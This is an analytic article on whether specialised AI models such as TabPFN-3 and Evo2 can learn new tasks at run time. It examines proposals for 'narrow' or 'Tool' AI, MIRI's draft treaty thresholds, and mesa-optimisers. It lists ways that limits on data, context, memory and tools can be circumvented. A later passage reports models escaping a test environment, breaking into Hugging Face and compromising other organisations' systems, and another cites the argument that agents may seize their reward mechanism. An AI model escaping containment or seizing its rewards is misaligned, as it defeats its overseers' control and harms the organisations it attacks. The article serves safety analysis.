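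A more serious problem is that reach and efficiency aren't entirely separate. Reach is the set of tasks on which a model improves with more examples, but a model can hold only a limited number of them. A nearest-neighbour program with a memory of 1,000 examples would never learn to tell whether a 20-bit string has an odd or even number of 1s, although the theorem guarantees that it would succeed given enough examples. A statement about a model's reach is therefore informative only if it specifies how many examples the model receives and how accurate it has to become.

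A description of this kind is more accurate for TabPFN-3 and Evo2 than either "narrow" or "general". TabPFN-3, for instance, learns well from small and medium-sized tables but often falls behind conventional methods above 100,000 rows. Calling it narrow would lead people to underestimate how many subjects it can learn about, while calling it general would suggest it can learn tasks that don't fit in a table.

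## What learned learning means for proposals to rely on narrow AI

Some people who think general AI is too dangerous propose building powerful specialised systems instead. One system might design drugs and another check the strength of bridges, but neither could do the other's job or run a company. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls this "Tool AI". He thinks the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and capability, and places AlphaGo among the least worrying systems because it is capable but narrow and easy to control. He argues that people would lose little by building only tools like these, since medicine and physics already have talented researchers who could use them.

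Others favour specialisation because they expect it to give better results. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that developers will need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but that the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes small expert models, each restricted to a curated body of text, and a lightweight program that divides each problem among them.

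The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, describes a purer version in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. A weak AI would extract the medical facts from research papers and rewrite them in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it learns nothing about human psychology, the wider world or how to reprogram itself. MIRI would still be cautious about making such a system too large.

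### What restricting the data restricts

These proposals assume that restricting a system's training data restricts what it can do. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, attributes much of narrow AI's safety to the conditions under which people build it, such as bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. That describes an ordinary image classifier well. But if outer training also produces a learning procedure within the model, removing a subject from the data removes the model's knowledge of it but may not prevent the model from learning about it later.

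TabPFN-3's outer training contained no chemistry, yet the model learned from Glomsrud and colleagues' table of compounds to predict how sensitive explosives are to impact. A developer could not have prevented this use by filtering the outer training data, because it contained no chemistry to remove.

How much this matters depends on what people could do without the model. Anyone with the same table could train XGBoost on it, and TabPFN-3's typical error was only about 13% lower than XGBoost's. The scarce resource was the laboratory measurements, which neither program could supply.

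Researchers have also measured only modest transfer in specialised models. Evo2, for example, reached 41% accuracy on simple bit-string rules. Input formats and missing knowledge still limit these models, and nobody has shown that any of them could learn to deceive a person or break into a computer from material in its input.

For today's specialised models, the assumption is false as a general rule but often a fair approximation. It will become less reliable as learned procedures improve. Some have improved quickly, such as TabPFN, which went from handling 1,000 rows of data to a million in three years.

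### Five ways to limit a learner

Filtering the training data still blocks the easiest route to harm, which is to ask a model for something it already knows. But developers may be unable to keep the data narrow. In experiments on a synthetic task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill, because the skill depended on simpler ones. Cutting a general model down to one skill is difficult too, since the parts of a network that a developer can remove often don't correspond to distinct skills.

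A single subject can also contain many different tasks. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer trained only on scrambled handwritten digits, but with enough different scramblings it could learn to classify clothing. To limit what a model can learn to do, a developer would have to limit the variety of its training tasks as well as their subject, which could make the model worse at its intended job.

A model's input and output formats are easier to check than its training set. A chess engine that can output only legal moves can't write malicious software, whatever it has learned. But most formats can carry more than their designers intended. Each nucleotide can encode two bits, so an input of a million nucleotides can hold 250,000 bytes of any file, although Evo2 might not be able to make much use of it. A model with simple outputs can also be part of a more powerful system. TabPFN-3 can only fill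 in a column, but another program could propose thousands of molecules, use TabPFN-3 to score them and keep the best.

A short context prevents a model from learning anything that takes long experience, but a context short enough to do this may also be too short for useful work. In the bit-string test each example took 17 letters, so a developer who wanted to limit Evo2 to eight examples and a query would have to cut its context to 144 letters, which is too short for a single 251-letter sequence from the promoter test. Breslow and colleagues report that the smallest Evo2 model accepts 8,192 letters and the larger ones a million, far more than any of their tests required. A short context also gives little protection against an efficient learner. GPT-5 could identify an automaton from 29 outputs once it knew what kind of rule to look for.

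Clearing a system's memory after each session stops it from building skills over weeks or carrying a plan from one day to the next. But this fails if the system can keep notes in a shared file or database, or if users save a useful set of examples and reload it.

A model without tools learns only from what people give it and affects the world only through people who act on its answers. If it has tools, it can run experiments, execute code or train another model, which may not have the same restrictions. General models have already got past limits of this kind. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models compromised the systems of three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them with internet access. The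 Anthropic case is more relevant to narrow systems, because a model needs no ingenuity to gain access through a mistake like that.

Limits on memory, tools and input length usually depend on the software around a model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can remove these limits. The Evo2 models, for example, are available under an open licence.

Restricting each model separately doesn't restrict a system made of several. Aguirre accepts that a combination of narrow parts could be highly general and capable. He would rely on people to monitor how the parts work together, and on mathematical proofs that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Keep The Future Human concedes that such proofs are feasible today only for short programs and simple properties. The case for a composite system's safety therefore depends much more on monitoring and proofs than on the narrowness of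 its parts.

### A test for unexpected learners

Developers can't choose sensible limits without knowing whether their model can learn new tasks, and they can't find this out by asking it about other subjects. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model specialised in the Timoshenko theory of how beams bend. When researchers asked it about history, literature or general physics, it repeated itself and gave no coherent answer. This is good evidence that its competence is limited, but it doesn't show whether the model can learn tasks outside its specialty. Evo2 can learn rules about bit strings, even though it couldn't answer a question about history either.

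The experiment on Evo2 can be adapted into a general test:

1. Invent a large set of rules unrelated to the model's subject, such as reversing a string.
2. Write the inputs and outputs in the model's own alphabet, choosing the symbols at random in each trial.
3. Give the model 1, 2, 4 and so on up to at least 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new input.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of simple methods, such as giving the most common output or copying the output of the most similar input. Repeat the test with the outputs shuffled among the examples.
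5. Plot accuracy against the number of examples.

The model is inferring something about the rules if its curve rises above those of the simple methods and shuffling the outputs removes the gain. The hidden rule would connect the columns for a model that reads tables, and would govern an unfamiliar game for an agent.

The result of a test depends heavily on the number of examples. The Evo2 model with one billion weights first clearly beat the most-common-output method at 64 examples, the 7-billion-weight model at 32, and the largest at 16, so a test that stopped at eight would not have shown a clear advantage for any of them.

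The rules also need to vary in difficulty. Breslow and colleagues counted how many of the eight input bits affected each rule's output. The largest Evo2 and Qwen3 models were almost perfect on constant rules, where no bit affected the output. On rules that used four bits, Evo2 was right more than 40% of the time and Qwen3 less than 20%. Evo2 fell to about 20% on rules that used all eight. A test with only the hardest rules could therefore miss a model that can learn, while a model could pass a test with only constant rules by copying.

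A flat learning curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because the test's format may have kept the model from learning, as happened when Qwen3 mostly failed to learn to repeat unbroken strings of digits. A tester should try several formats and rerun the test whenever the developer lengthens the model's context or gives it new tools.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Governments that wanted to permit narrow AI and stop general AI would have to write the distinction into law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, drafts a treaty for this purpose. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence while people keep using existing and specialised systems.

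The draft's definition of AI includes systems that can "learn from experience and improve performance", so it covers models that learn only at run time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too broad, and they don't want it to include spellcheckers or image recognition. The main controls apply to training runs, which the draft defines as processes that optimise an AI's parameters. In-context learning changes no parameters, so it is not a training run. The draft also explicitly excludes prompting from the methods used to create frontier models. A model like Hope, which updates some of its weights as it processes input, would be carrying out a very small training run.

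This treats a context differently from a change to the weights, although Dherin and colleagues showed that a context can have the same effect on one answer as a weight change. A practical reason for the distinction is that, according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors can much more easily verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

New training runs under 10²² operations would need no approval. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved techniques. Anything larger would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The table shows how these limits would apply to five models if developers trained them from scratch under the agreement. The figures for the two smaller Evo2 models assume six operations per weight per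 token.

| Model | Training operations | Under the agreement | Accuracy on bit strings, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Roughly 10²¹ | No approval needed | Not tested |
| Evo2, 1 billion weights | 6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 30.8% |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | 41.0% |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | 33.8% |

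The figure for TabPFN-3 is a rough estimate. It assumes that the model trained on 130 million tables, the number reported for TabPFN, and that the average table had 1,000 rows and 20 columns, or 20,000 cells. At six operations per weight for each cell, training the model's 58 million weights would take 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, because many weights process whole rows instead of cells and the training tables may have been much larger. But it would have to be about a thousand times higher to reach the upper threshold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the agreement would leave unmonitored, could perform 9 × 10²⁰ operations in about a day.

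The two larger Evo2 models learned equally well from examples, although one used 22 times as much computation as the other. Computation is therefore a poor guide to how broadly a model can learn. Scher and colleagues based their thresholds on it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They aim to prevent superintelligence, not run-time learning, so allowing TabPFN-3 is consistent with their aim. But using the thresholds to separate narrow models from general ones would give some odd results, since it would mean prohibiting a model of DNA while allowing TabPFN-3, a versatile learner.

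The largest Evo2 model might still qualify for an exception. The coalition's technical body could authorise larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. Another version of the rules, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, requires a two-thirds vote of the governing council instead. Both versions grant exceptions largely by field of use, but a model's field doesn't determine what it can learn, so a licence for a medical model should also depend on a test of its run-time learning. The draft would already allow such a test, because officials could request copies of a model during training and pause the run if they found worrying capabilities.

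The draft also restricts research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would permit work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, but control or ban methods that greatly improve general-purpose systems or make them much cheaper to train. Research on learned procedures can fall into both categories. For example, a better generator of synthetic tables helps hospitals and factories but also produces a model that can learn more kinds of task. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play method would probably be restricted because it is meant to train a general learner, even though their models are far too small to reach any threshold.

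Without limits on research, the thresholds would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as capable as the largest Evo2 model below the upper threshold within nine months, and below the lower one within five years.

A law can also avoid the distinction between narrow and general. Mondaq reports that a bill introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026 defines superintelligence by its capability to neutralise or get round human authorities, and so seriously damage national security. Under this definition, a system's training data and breadth are irrelevant. But regulators would still have to decide whether to count a capability that the system doesn't have yet but could learn from documents a user supplies.

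### Learners and optimisers with goals

A learned procedure is different from a learned goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) considered whether outer training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, which they called a *mesa-optimiser*. Such a model searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Because outer training selects a model for its results, this internal objective may differ from the one its developers intended and lead to different behaviour in new situations.

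TabPFN-3 has a learned procedure, but nothing suggests that it tries to bring about any state of the world. A transformer that fits a line by something like gradient descent might technically count as an optimiser, because it reduces an error. But that error concerns only the examples in its input, and the transformer cannot reduce it by changing anything outside that input. Conversely, a system could search for plans that serve a fixed objective without learning anything new at run time.

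Agents are a harder case. Grigsby and colleagues' simulated robot ignored rewards for crouching. An acquired goal of walking forwards would explain this, but so would habit, equally well, because the robot had only ever practised walking forwards. Fang and Rajan's maze transformers reached their rewards, but probably without planning a route.

If an agent did have a goal of its own, its ability to learn could make it more dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained on rewards may try to take control of the mechanism that delivers them. An agent that had never done so in training would need a good understanding of computing and machine learning to expect this to work. An agent trained on narrow data might lack that understanding, but if training had made it a strong general learner, it could acquire the understanding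 at run time, given access to technical documents.

To establish that a particular learner has a goal, researchers would have to find a representation of an objective inside it, then show that altering this representation changes what the learner tries to achieve without changing what it knows about its environment. The learner should also pursue the same outcome by new means when its usual route is blocked. Whether the ability to learn makes such goals more likely is a separate question. To test this, researchers could train two groups of agents to the same level of performance, one on tasks that require learning at run time and the other on tasks that don't, and then look for these signs in both.
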